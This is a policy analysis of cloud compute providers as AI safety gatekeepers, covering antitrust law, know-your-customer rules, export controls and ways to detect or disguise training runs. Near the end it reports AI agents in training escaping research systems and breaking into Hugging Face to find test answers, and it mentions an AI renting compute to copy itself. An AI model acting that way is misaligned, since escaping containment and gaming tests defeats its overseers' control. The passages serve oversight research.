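Enforcing a certificate can also be a boycott if providers organise it themselves. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), which Goldberg cited in Silver's case, a company said that its gas heater had twice failed to win the American Gas Association's seal of approval. Gas utilities in the association refused to supply gas for heaters without the seal. The company alleged that the tests were not objective and that some of its competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described a per se violation. In a similar scheme for AI, providers would withhold compute instead of gas, and a developer that failed the test would have the same complaint if its competitors had helped to set it.

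A sincere belief that the rule protects the public may not be a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument, because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Compute providers would meet a similar objection if they argued that competition among AI developers was too dangerous. They could more plausibly defend a narrow technical standard that left developers free to compete in every other way.

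Companies can exclude rivals deliberately. In 1980 makers of steel tubing for electrical wires recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic tubing in its model electrical code. They won by 394 votes to 390. Their stated concern was toxic fumes in a fire, but plastic tubing also threatened their sales. A jury awarded a plastic tubing maker $3.8 million in damages, before tripling, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). The Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit everyone when they rest on objective expert judgement and are set through procedures that keep interested companies from biasing the process.

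A compute SRO could be manipulated in less obvious ways. For example, it might require a test that costs a large developer a day's revenue and a start-up a year's. Thomas notes that established AI companies would have an interest in defining membership to their own advantage, since membership determines who pays for compliance and who votes. Cloud companies with stakes in those developers could have the same interest. But a rule that burdens start-ups more is not necessarily a pretext, because a start-up's model can be as dangerous as a large developer's.

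### A statutory exemption or a defence agreement

The most reliable protection would be a law. Thomas proposes an antitrust exception for safety coordination in a statute creating an SRO of AI developers, and Congress could extend it to providers that refuse service. The law would have to name the conduct it protects, because courts read exemptions narrowly. For example, it might cover an agreement to refuse service to a developer whose certificate the SRO had revoked, but not an agreement on prices. To prevent abuse, Congress could require agency approval of each rule, reasons for each refusal and a quick appeal.

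Thomas suggests that the President could act sooner under the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that gives the government powers over industry for national defence. The government could sponsor a voluntary agreement among AI developers, who would set testing guidelines without risking antitrust liability. Section 708 of the Act sets strict conditions for such an agreement:

- The President must find conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. Only an official whom the Senate has confirmed can exercise this power on the President's behalf.
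- The Attorney General must give permission, after consulting the chair of the FTC, before that official starts consulting companies about an agreement.
- The government must announce the meetings, chair them and keep a full transcript.
- The sponsoring official must certify that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve its purpose.
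- The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it.

A company that follows the agreement gains a defence against antitrust claims, but it must prove that it stayed within the agreement's terms. It loses the defence if it acted in order to violate antitrust law. The Act also offers some protection against breach-of-contract claims over actions taken during an emergency, which would matter to a provider that had promised a developer years of capacity.

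Compute providers would need to join the developers' agreement or make their own. The government has mostly used Section 708 to help companies supply things together, such as ships for the military or medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. Providers would use it to withhold compute from an American company, and a court might doubt that Congress intended that. Section 708 therefore seems better suited to agreeing on tests than to enforcing them.

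The Justice Department can also tell companies by letter, in advance, that it does not plan to challenge an arrangement. The letter costs little and would show that the providers had taken advice, but a developer that was refused service could still sue.

### The European gatekeeper decisions

European regulators have been more concerned that cloud companies have too much power over their customers. They designate gatekeepers, in the European sense, under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). In November 2025, the European Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure should have that status, and a third into whether the DMA's obligations suit cloud computing (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025).

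On 25 June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft its preliminary view that they should be gatekeepers for cloud. In *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), it calls AWS and Azure an important gateway between businesses and their customers. It points to their long lead in the market, heavy investment and the cost of switching to a rival. The two services also appear to keep much of the new demand that AI creates.

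In *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, Stan (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a draft decision confirmed this view. The Commission made no final decision in November. On 6 December, Pritchard (2026) reported in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* that two unnamed sources still expected both designations but that the Commission had not announced them.

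The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, opposes the move. The DMA presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Neither cloud service meets those thresholds, so the Commission has to prove its case with other evidence. ICLE's *Clouded Judgment* (2026) argues that the Commission has confused size with control, because a shop that runs its website on AWS does not reach customers through AWS the way an app developer reaches them through an app store. ICLE also points to falling prices, customers that use several clouds, and the unexplained omission of Google Cloud. The Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* takes the opposite view and accuses Amazon and Microsoft of locking in customers and shutting out competitors.

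If the Commission confirms the designations, the companies will have six months to comply. The duties listed in Foo's *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules* include limits on favouring the companies' own products, and requirements to work with rival services and let customers move their data. According to Stan, the maximum fine is 10% of global sales, or 20% for repeated breaches.

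None of these duties would clearly stop a provider from suspending an unsafe developer. The DMA requires fair and non-discriminatory terms of access, but only for app stores, search engines and social networks. The Commission could extend that duty to cloud after its third investigation. A provider would then need to apply its safety terms equally to all developers, including those it had invested in. The more immediate effect would be to reduce providers' leverage, because a customer that can move its data easily has less to fear from any one provider. From 12 January 2027, another EU law, the Data Act, will ban charges for switching cloud providers.

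Older European rules on dominant companies could be a bigger obstacle. The toolmaker Hilti had tried to stop customers from using rivals' nails in its nail guns, saying the nails were unsafe. In 1991 an EU court ruled that public authorities should deal with dangerous products, and that a dominant company should not do so by itself. The ruling would apply to a cloud company only if regulators showed that the company was dominant, which is a different standard from the DMA's. But it suggests that a dominant provider would face less legal risk if it refused a developer that had failed an official test than if it refused one that had failed the provider's own test.

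### Clouds as utilities

Some American scholars would go further than the DMA and regulate cloud companies as utilities. Railways, telephone networks and electricity companies have traditionally had to serve everyone on reasonable and equal terms, because customers have few alternatives and cannot easily do without the service. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, apply this tradition to the AI industry, including cloud computing. They worry that a company that both rents out compute and builds models can favour its own models. They propose remedies that include duties to treat customers equally and rules separating the two businesses.

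Refusing service is most effective at enforcing safety when a developer cannot get compute elsewhere, but that is also when a duty to serve is easiest to justify. If ICLE is right that customers can switch between clouds, the case for treating clouds as utilities is weaker, but each provider also has less power to enforce its terms.

A duty to serve could still let providers refuse dangerous customers. US airlines must generally carry the public without unreasonable discrimination, but federal law lets them refuse a passenger who might endanger safety. A law for cloud companies could include a similar exception, with a regulator approving the grounds for refusal in advance. Providers could no longer set their own safety terms, but a developer would find it harder to portray a refusal on approved grounds as an attack by a competitor.

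## Know-your-customer rules for rented AI compute

A cloud company can refuse particular customers only if it knows who they are. For decades, know-your-customer (KYC) rules have required banks to verify clients' identities, keep records and report certain activity to the government. Since 2021, American officials and researchers have tried to extend these duties to compute providers, but so far only export controls aimed mainly at China have taken effect.

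### Egan and Heim's proposal

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still legally rent the same chips through the cloud. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommended that the government require providers to check their largest AI customers. It opposed a complete ban on renting to China because a ban might push Chinese customers towards other suppliers. Renting also lets the provider see how much compute a customer uses and cut off access at any time, while exported chips can't be recalled.

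The checks would start at roughly the amount of compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4 or Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Only a handful of models had reached that level in 2023, and GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Egan and Heim expected more models to reach it and wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly. Providers would add up each customer's usage from the chip-hours on its bill, with warnings at perhaps 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. The provider would usually know much earlier that a customer was likely to reach it, because customers negotiate orders of this size with a sales team.

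A provider would collect the customer's registration documents, the names of its directors and the identities of its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or controls it in practice. It would check these details against government registries. It would also ask in general terms what the compute was for, and watch for usage that did not match the answer.

Cloud providers would report only customers that matched a high-risk profile, and the reports would go to a new unit in the US Commerce Department. Most of the suggested warning signs are foreign links, such as being on a US sanctions list or having directors affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern. Another is a request for far more compute than the current leading models use, which might well come from an American developer. The government could order the provider to pause or end the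 service, so the provider would not have to judge the danger itself.

Developers might try to avoid the checks by dividing a project among several providers, much as some bank customers split up large transactions to stay below a $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch this, with guidance from the antitrust authorities on what they may tell each other. They also mention that an AI model might try to rent compute to copy itself. A provider could stop it by confirming that every customer is a real legal entity.

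### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and Egan developed the idea with six co-authors in 2024. *Governing Through the Cloud* divides a provider's possible work into four roles, and companies already do some of it:

| Role | Existing practice | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protecting data centres and customers' data | Shared standards to prevent the theft of AI models |
| Record keeper | Keeping billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware | Organising these records so that regulators can use them |
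| Verifier | Checking payment details and, to varying degrees, identity | Confirming who large customers are, what kind of work they are doing and whether they hold any licence the law requires |
| Enforcer | Closing accounts for unpaid bills or breaches of contract | Refusing compute to developers that break AI rules |

The first two roles would mostly need better organisation, since providers already hold much of the information. Verification is harder, because usage records do not show which data a developer trained on or which safety tests it ran.

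Enforcement would be the biggest change, although other industries do something similar. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding when regulations require it, without having to decide themselves whether a passenger is a terrorist.

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes applying the same duties to companies that use their own data centres, because a developer could otherwise avoid them by calling its computing internal. Google's cloud business, for example, would then be checking Google's own AI researchers, so a government inspector would have to do most of the real checking in such cases.

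### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The first attempt to turn these ideas into US law combined two executive orders. Donald Trump signed the first on 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office, after hackers linked to Russia had broken into government networks. It required the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers that trained large models. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1970s law that gives the President emergency powers to deal with threats from abroad. That helps explain why the resulting rule would have covered only foreign customers.

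Commerce published the draft on 29 January 2024. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the department's export-control agency set out three main powers and duties:

- Providers would verify the identity of every foreign customer, and make sure that foreign companies reselling their services did so too.
- They would tell Commerce when they knew that a deal could let a foreign customer train a large model with the potential to help with cyberattacks.
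- After an investigation, Commerce could make them close or restrict accounts belonging to a particular foreign person, or to people in a country that many attackers used.

*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) lists what providers would have had to collect, including names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses and beneficial owners. Reports on training runs would also have included the expected compute, the start and end dates, and the customer's cybersecurity practices. The draft rule did not set the model size that would trigger a report. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence*, Commerce planned to set the technical conditions in later rules.

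ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology think tank, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but called the proposed methods ineffective. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, warned of harm to many kinds of businesses, to users' privacy and ultimately to national security. When Commerce first asked for views in 2021, some companies had already said that skilled hackers would get around identity checks and that foreign customers might move to foreign clouds.

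The objection about evasion applies strongly to hackers, who may need only a few servers for a few days, but less to large training runs, which need thousands of connected chips and months of planning. The proposal would have required identity checks for both, and even for a foreign bakery hosting its website on an American cloud. Providers would also have had to collect enough information from American customers to confirm that they were American. Egan and Heim had suggested a light check for everyone and a thorough one only above the threshold.

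Allison and Triolo also warn that companies might challenge the use of emergency powers in court, and that foreign governments might dislike American companies passing details of their citizens' AI projects to Washington. A group of French experts had already told President Emmanuel Macron that the plan threatened trade secrets.

Banks' experience supports some of these worries. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Banks largely ignored the reporting rules for more than a decade because regulators did not enforce them, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. A bank risks a fine for missing a suspicious transaction but rarely for reporting a harmless one, and by 2023 the US Treasury was receiving more than four million suspicious activity reports a year.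 Banks also drop clients that look risky. In a 2018 survey by the Government Accountability Office, about 80% of banks near the Mexican border said they had closed accounts over money-laundering concerns. A rule limited to frontier training would produce few reports, and providers would be reluctant to drop customers worth billions. They would be more likely to drop small foreign start-ups whose business would not cover the cost of checking them.

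The draft rule lost one of its two legal bases in January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's AI order, including its instruction to collect reports on training runs. Trump's own 2021 order survived, so Commerce could still require identity checks, but it appears never to have finished the rule. FR Tracker, an independent index of federal rules, shows no final version in its entry for *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). American providers therefore still have no general federal duty to verify who rents their chips or to report large training runs.

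### California's SB 1047

California nearly imposed such duties covering American customers too. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in August 2024, would mainly have regulated developers, requiring them to write safety plans for models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. A separate section covered companies that operated computing clusters.

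The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines on a fast data-centre network that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second. That is equivalent to 100,000 chips each doing a thousand trillion operations a second. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. When a customer used enough compute to train a model that the bill covered, the operator needed written procedures to:

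- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, contact details, and means and source of payment;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- repeat these checks each time the customer again used that much compute;
- record the internet addresses from which the customer connected, and when;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
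- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models.

The last duty went further than the Commerce proposal because it applied to any customer and required that a shutdown always be technically possible. But the bill did not specify when the provider had to carry one out. A provider that noticed something alarming would still have had to decide for itself whether to do so, and would have risked a lawsuit if it misjudged the situation.

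The definition also excluded clusters half as powerful, although one could have reached 10^26 operations in just over three weeks. The penalties were small compared with the contracts involved. An operator faced at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a cap of $10 million for a related series of violations.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied whether or not a system was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection applies to any rule that depends on a compute threshold, though neither was specific to cloud companies.

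SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, kept SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster but dropped the duties for operators of private ones. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also regulates developers and not their suppliers. These laws still give a provider something definite to check. For example, it could make a published safety framework a condition of service and confirm in minutes that one existed, though not that the developer was following it.

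### Export controls on remote access

Congress and the Commerce Department have gone further with customers from China. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), Commerce decided in 2009 that providing compute over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A data centre could therefore rent chips to a company that was not allowed to buy them.

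The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce clear authority over such rentals. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the department could restrict remote use of American technology that posed a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, require licences for remote access, and penalise violations. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced their own version the previous month. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, criticises the Senate text for defining cloud services too narrowly.

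The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), and the Senate does not appear to have passed it since. Even if it became law, providers would have no new duties until Commerce wrote rules under it.

Commerce has closed part of the gap itself, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule controls the chips that go into a data centre, not the rental of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

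Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, would reach that level. Even at full speed, those chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule affects customers far below the frontier. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across them.

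Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This is effectively a KYC duty. Commerce could still change the rule after the comment period ends in January.

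Selling a chip within the United States is not an export, so the rule appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents from a data centre in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act could cover such rentals.

Commerce has also tried to use KYC inside China. Under a January rule (Federal Register, 2026), Chinese buyers of certain American chips must screen their users to keep unauthorised parties from accessing the chips remotely. American officials will find it hard to check how carefully companies in China do this screening.

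A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would require less of providers. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it on 26 June 2026, and it would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) describes the reporting as voluntary, so a provider could choose not to report a profitable customer.

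### Identity and safety

Nearly all these measures concern who the customer is rather than whether its model is safe. They grew out of export controls and efforts to stop hackers, where the danger lies mostly in who the customer is. But every provider already knows who leading American developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI are, and checking their addresses and owners would reveal nothing about how carefully they test their models. The federal measures also mostly exclude American customers.

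A few of the proposals touch on safety. Egan and Heim suggested that providers could ask a developer to confirm that it followed safe practices, if the government made the industry's voluntary commitments mandatory. The Commerce proposal might also have produced some information about safety testing, but Allison and Triolo expected providers to rely on customers to supply it. In both cases, providers would not be verifying a developer's claims if they only passed them on.

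Identity checks would be more useful alongside safety certificates. Suppose a safety body revoked a developer's certificate, and the developer then set up a new company to rent chips from another cloud provider. That provider would discover the old developer if it traced the new company's owners, but not if it checked only the company's name. The November rule already requires providers to trace owners when looking for Chinese customers.

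## A large training run on a rented cluster

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 AI chips from one cloud company to train a model with 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order. The developer reserves the chips, starts the run and has a finished model about two weeks later, which it uses internally before releasing it to the public. The cloud company can see and stop different things at each stage.

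A safety condition might depend on how much compute the developer used, what kind of work the chips were doing, or whether the resulting model is dangerous. A provider can use its data to measure the compute well and partly identify the kind of work, but can learn hardly anything about whether the model is dangerous.

### Reservation and start

The provider learns the size of the project before training begins, because the order specifies the number and type of chips and the network that connects them. Very few customers need tens of thousands of AI chips on one fast network. The provider can refuse the order or attach conditions to it. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests, for example, withholding compute for a very large run until the developer proves it has notified the government.

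A refusal before the run starts wastes no work and leaves the developer time to appeal. After that, the provider can still cut off the customer's account within minutes, but it cannot pick out one model to stop without seeing the customer's code or data. It would have to shut down the whole cluster, including any harmless work on it.

### Counting the operations

While the run is under way, the provider can estimate its training compute with a simple formula:

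FLOP = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Peak operations per second is the top speed of one chip. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. If each chip can do 2 × 10^15 operations a second and utilisation is 40%, the cluster performs 8 × 10^19 operations a second. It reaches 10^26 operations after 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days.

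The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its billing records, which customers can hardly falsify, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. Only utilisation is uncertain, and even a poor guess at it gives a useful estimate, since the run would take 19.3 days at 30% and 11.6 days at 50%. Power readings or the chips' activity counters can narrow the estimate.

The result is an upper limit for any single model, because the developer might have trained several smaller models or left some chips idle. The provider needs to know more about the work to tell these cases apart.

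A two-week run also leaves little time to resolve a dispute. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a warning at half the threshold would reach the provider after about a week. Nasdaq aims to hear a delisting case within 45 days, and the developer could finish three such runs in that time. A provider would therefore need to settle its conditions when the customer reserves the chips, and shut down a run midway only in an emergency.

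### A run split among three providers

If the developer rents a third of the chips from each of three cloud companies, it reaches the threshold after 14.5 days, but each company has counted only about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Each company's count would take another 29 days to reach the threshold. Using several suppliers is not suspicious in itself, since Anthropic and others do it for ordinary commercial reasons.

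If providers shared their records, the total could be calculated. Each provider would have to report the customer's verified identity and ultimate owner, the number and type of chips, the dates and the estimated operations. The operations would add up to 10^26, but that would not prove that the three parts belonged to one model. Heavy data traffic between the clusters would be a clue, and providers already meter traffic in and out. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends tracking the speed of a customer's computing as well as the total. An order for 33,000 chips is large enough to notice on the first day, even if the total is still low.

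A supervising agency or an SRO could hold these records so that competing providers would not have to exchange customer data directly. Someone would also have to check what providers reported. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that auditors examine how much computing capacity a cloud company has supplied to each customer. They think such audits could begin within about a year, but rate them only moderately effective and relatively invasive. The proposal is meant for export controls, but the same audit could expose a provider that under-reported usage by a developer it had invested in.

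Very large runs are harder to split unnoticed. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last one, so if the threshold sits just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 companies that rent out AI chips, but only a limited number can supply enough for a frontier model. A developer whose run is only slightly over the threshold would need just two providers.

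### Telling training from other work

A cluster that answers users' questions can perform as many operations as one that trains a model, but training has a recognisable pattern. The chips compute together, then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second in large runs. During each exchange, power use falls and traffic between the chips rises. A training cluster also sends and receives little data over the internet, whereas one that serves the public constantly receives questions and sends answers.

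Providers already hold some of the data needed to recognise these patterns. Six cloud companies interviewed for *Governing Through the Cloud* said that they and others often collect such data to improve their services. The order size and hours of use in billing data give only a first indication of the type of work, so researchers have tried to classify it more precisely from technical measurements.

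One group of studies used records of more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used sensors built into Nvidia chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and data traffic once a second. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used an external probe clamped around the power cables of a single chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined whether one power meter for a whole data centre would be enough to detect training. It used simulated readings because data centre operators keep real ones private.

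| Data source | Tested on | Ordinary work | Hardest disguised case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster records | Over 3,000 jobs at MIT | 95% classified correctly | Not tested |
| Chip sensors (Rahman and Tajdari) | 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips at a time | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% detected |
| Probe on a chip's power cables (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 930 five-second recordings from one chip, plus 680 of disguised training | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule aimed at that disguise |
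| Data centre power meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated readings | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | As little as 27% detected in five minutes, but 87% of runs within a day |

These figures are not directly comparable, since each study set a different task. The largest real test of disguised training used eight chips, not 100,000. Bigger runs may be easier to recognise because the chips have to exchange more data. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips at once. But researchers invented all of these disguises, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake might find better ones.

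Customers can disguise training by changing its timing or mixing it with other work, but this generally makes training slower or less efficient. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. In a small experiment by Kimpson and colleagues, training with the most effective disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same result. At that rate, the 14.5-day run would take about 28 days. Hiding the kind of work a developer is doing would therefore make the amount of compute it uses more conspicuous.

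With a 1% false-alarm rate on every five-minute observation, a cluster that never trained anything would trigger about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduce false alarms by combining the evidence from successive readings and raising an alarm as soon as it is strong enough. In their simulations, this caught 44% of training runs with one strong disguise in less than an hour, and 68% with another. They warn that the method detects a regular rhythm, which some other work also has, including large batches of questions put to a finished model. These error rates make automatic shutdowns far too risky, but a provider with a handful of frontier customers could respond to an alarm by asking the customer what it was doing.

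A growing part of training involves a model producing many answers and learning from the better ones, which partly resembles ordinary use of the model. The regular pattern of activity in earlier training may be harder to detect in this kind of work.

The method based on chip sensors also works only if the customer can't tamper with the readings, and the customers that matter most may be able to. According to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), frontier developers rent "bare metal" clusters, physical machines on which they run all the software themselves. They generally give the operator read-only access at most. The developer's software could report false readings or replay old ones. The provider would do better to rely on measurements taken outside the machines, such as on their power supply and the network, which it still controls.

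### Whether the model is dangerous

Two developers could train models on identical clusters for the same number of days. One might remove detailed information about dangerous viruses from its training data, while the other adds more. Their bills, power use and network traffic could look the same, whether or not either had tested its model.

Large amounts of compute make new and possibly dangerous abilities more likely, so a provider's data can help a safety body decide which developers to examine. The examination itself requires access to the model and people who know how to test it.

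A model can also cause harm before its developer finishes training it. Nanos and colleagues describe how AI agents that OpenAI was training in May 2026 exploited flaws in its research systems to reach the internet. In July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face detected the attack on 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover what its agents were doing until 19 July.

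A compute provider that only counted chip-hours would have had no reason to worry. One that monitored outgoing traffic might have noticed something odd, since training usually needs little contact with the outside world. But it would still have had to ask the developer what was going on, and in this case the developer did not know either.

### Confidentiality and checks inside the chip

Cloud companies generally promise not to look at customers' code or data unless the customer agrees, the service needs maintenance or the law requires it. Developers have good reason to insist on this, because a trained model can be worth billions of dollars and the cloud company may be building a rival model.

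Confidential computing might let a developer prove something about its model without revealing the model. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, have a protected mode called a trusted execution environment. It runs code without letting the machine's owner see inside, and can produce a signed statement of what ran. A developer could use it to run an agreed safety test and send the provider only the score and a digital fingerprint of the model. If the developer later deployed a different version, its fingerprint would not match.

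The provider would still depend on somebody else to choose the test and set a passing score. When *Governing Through the Cloud* appeared in 2024, nobody had fully proven these techniques in commercial use, and methods for verifying facts about a whole training run were less developed than those for verifying a test result. A provider that adopted confidential computing would also see less of what the customer had not agreed to disclose.

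Each chip could also count its own operations and report the total in a form its owner cannot change. This would be especially useful where the developer owns the chips and no provider keeps billing records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware-based checks and found that providers could already use billing records, while tamper-resistant counting still needed research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread enough. If chip companies started now, this would take until at least 2032.

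Nvidia designed the activity counters in current chips to find faults, not to catch dishonest owners. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) likewise points out that today's chips provide little information that an outsider can trust. Providers would therefore have to work mostly with bills, power meters and network data for the next several years.

### Tests of 25 AI clouds

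A gatekeeper also has to protect the models and records it holds. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates AI clouds, tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. The testers looked only for known weaknesses, some more than three years old, and used widely available AI models. Nanos and colleagues report finding "quite a few dead simple vulnerabilities".

Most of the serious problems involved poor separation between customers. At one provider, much of the software was over two years out of date, and a combination of weaknesses let the testers run their own code in a second customer account they had set up for the test. At another, a single access key could retrieve usage data for every customer, including banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. A shared compute register would contain the same kind of data, so a careless provider could leak its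 competitors' records as well as its own.

The evidence has limits. SemiAnalysis sells research to the industry, and its article describes individual failures at mostly unnamed providers, so it's hard to tell how common each problem was. The providers had lent these clusters for testing, whereas frontier developers rent far larger ones and usually don't share them. Either the provider confirmed or the testers verified a fix for every reported problem within a 90-day deadline, though some providers acted only after SemiAnalysis had told their customers and investors.

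Larger providers seem to have better security, but they can still have gaps. Microsoft's Azure passed four basic checks that an unnamed low-rated provider failed, but one of the Azure environments tested was running an outdated driver. Even good commercial security is probably not enough against hackers working for a government, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*. The Atlantic Council's *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026) concludes that the existing system for finding, disclosing and fixing cloud vulnerabilities is inadequate for AI.

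A provider with weak security can still count chip-hours and close an account. It is much less suited to tasks that require access to a developer's software or test results, and developers already limit what operators can see because of the security risk. Anyone who stole a finished model from a badly protected cluster could also run it elsewhere, where the provider has no control over it. A government that wanted providers to act as gatekeepers would therefore need to set security standards for them before giving them more information.

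### From finished model to public release

The training run produces a set of files. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a ten-gigabit connection could copy it to another data centre in under half an hour. The provider could see that data was leaving but would not normally know what it was. The developer would then still have the model even if the provider closed the account.

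The developer may then use the model internally for months, for example to write software or conduct research. This still requires chips, so the provider can slow the work by reducing the developer's capacity. The provider may be able to tell from power and traffic patterns that the cluster has switched from training to inference, which means running the finished model. It cannot see what the model is being used for, including whether it is helping to design its successor.

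A public release is visible to everyone, and serving millions of users takes many chips. A provider could refuse to supply them until the developer showed a safety certificate. But the developer could replace a provider more easily after release than during training. A large training run works best on one closely connected cluster, whereas a small group of chips can answer each user's question separately, so the developer could spread its users over many data centres and providers.

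### Ways around the gate

Several of the largest technology companies can train models in their own data centres, where no cloud provider can refuse them service. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests whistleblower schemes and government inspections for such cases. An external power meter like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated could help inspectors, because it would not rely on the owner's readings.

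Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by using more compute each time they run it, for instance by having it try a problem many times or reason longer before answering. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks while producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. With another technique, a small Qwen model performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

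This weakens any rule based on training compute. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that neither the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations nor the former American one of 10^26 counts compute used for inference. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the developer used much more compute at inference. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, 1,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in the same 14.5 days, and an order of that size would attract little attention.

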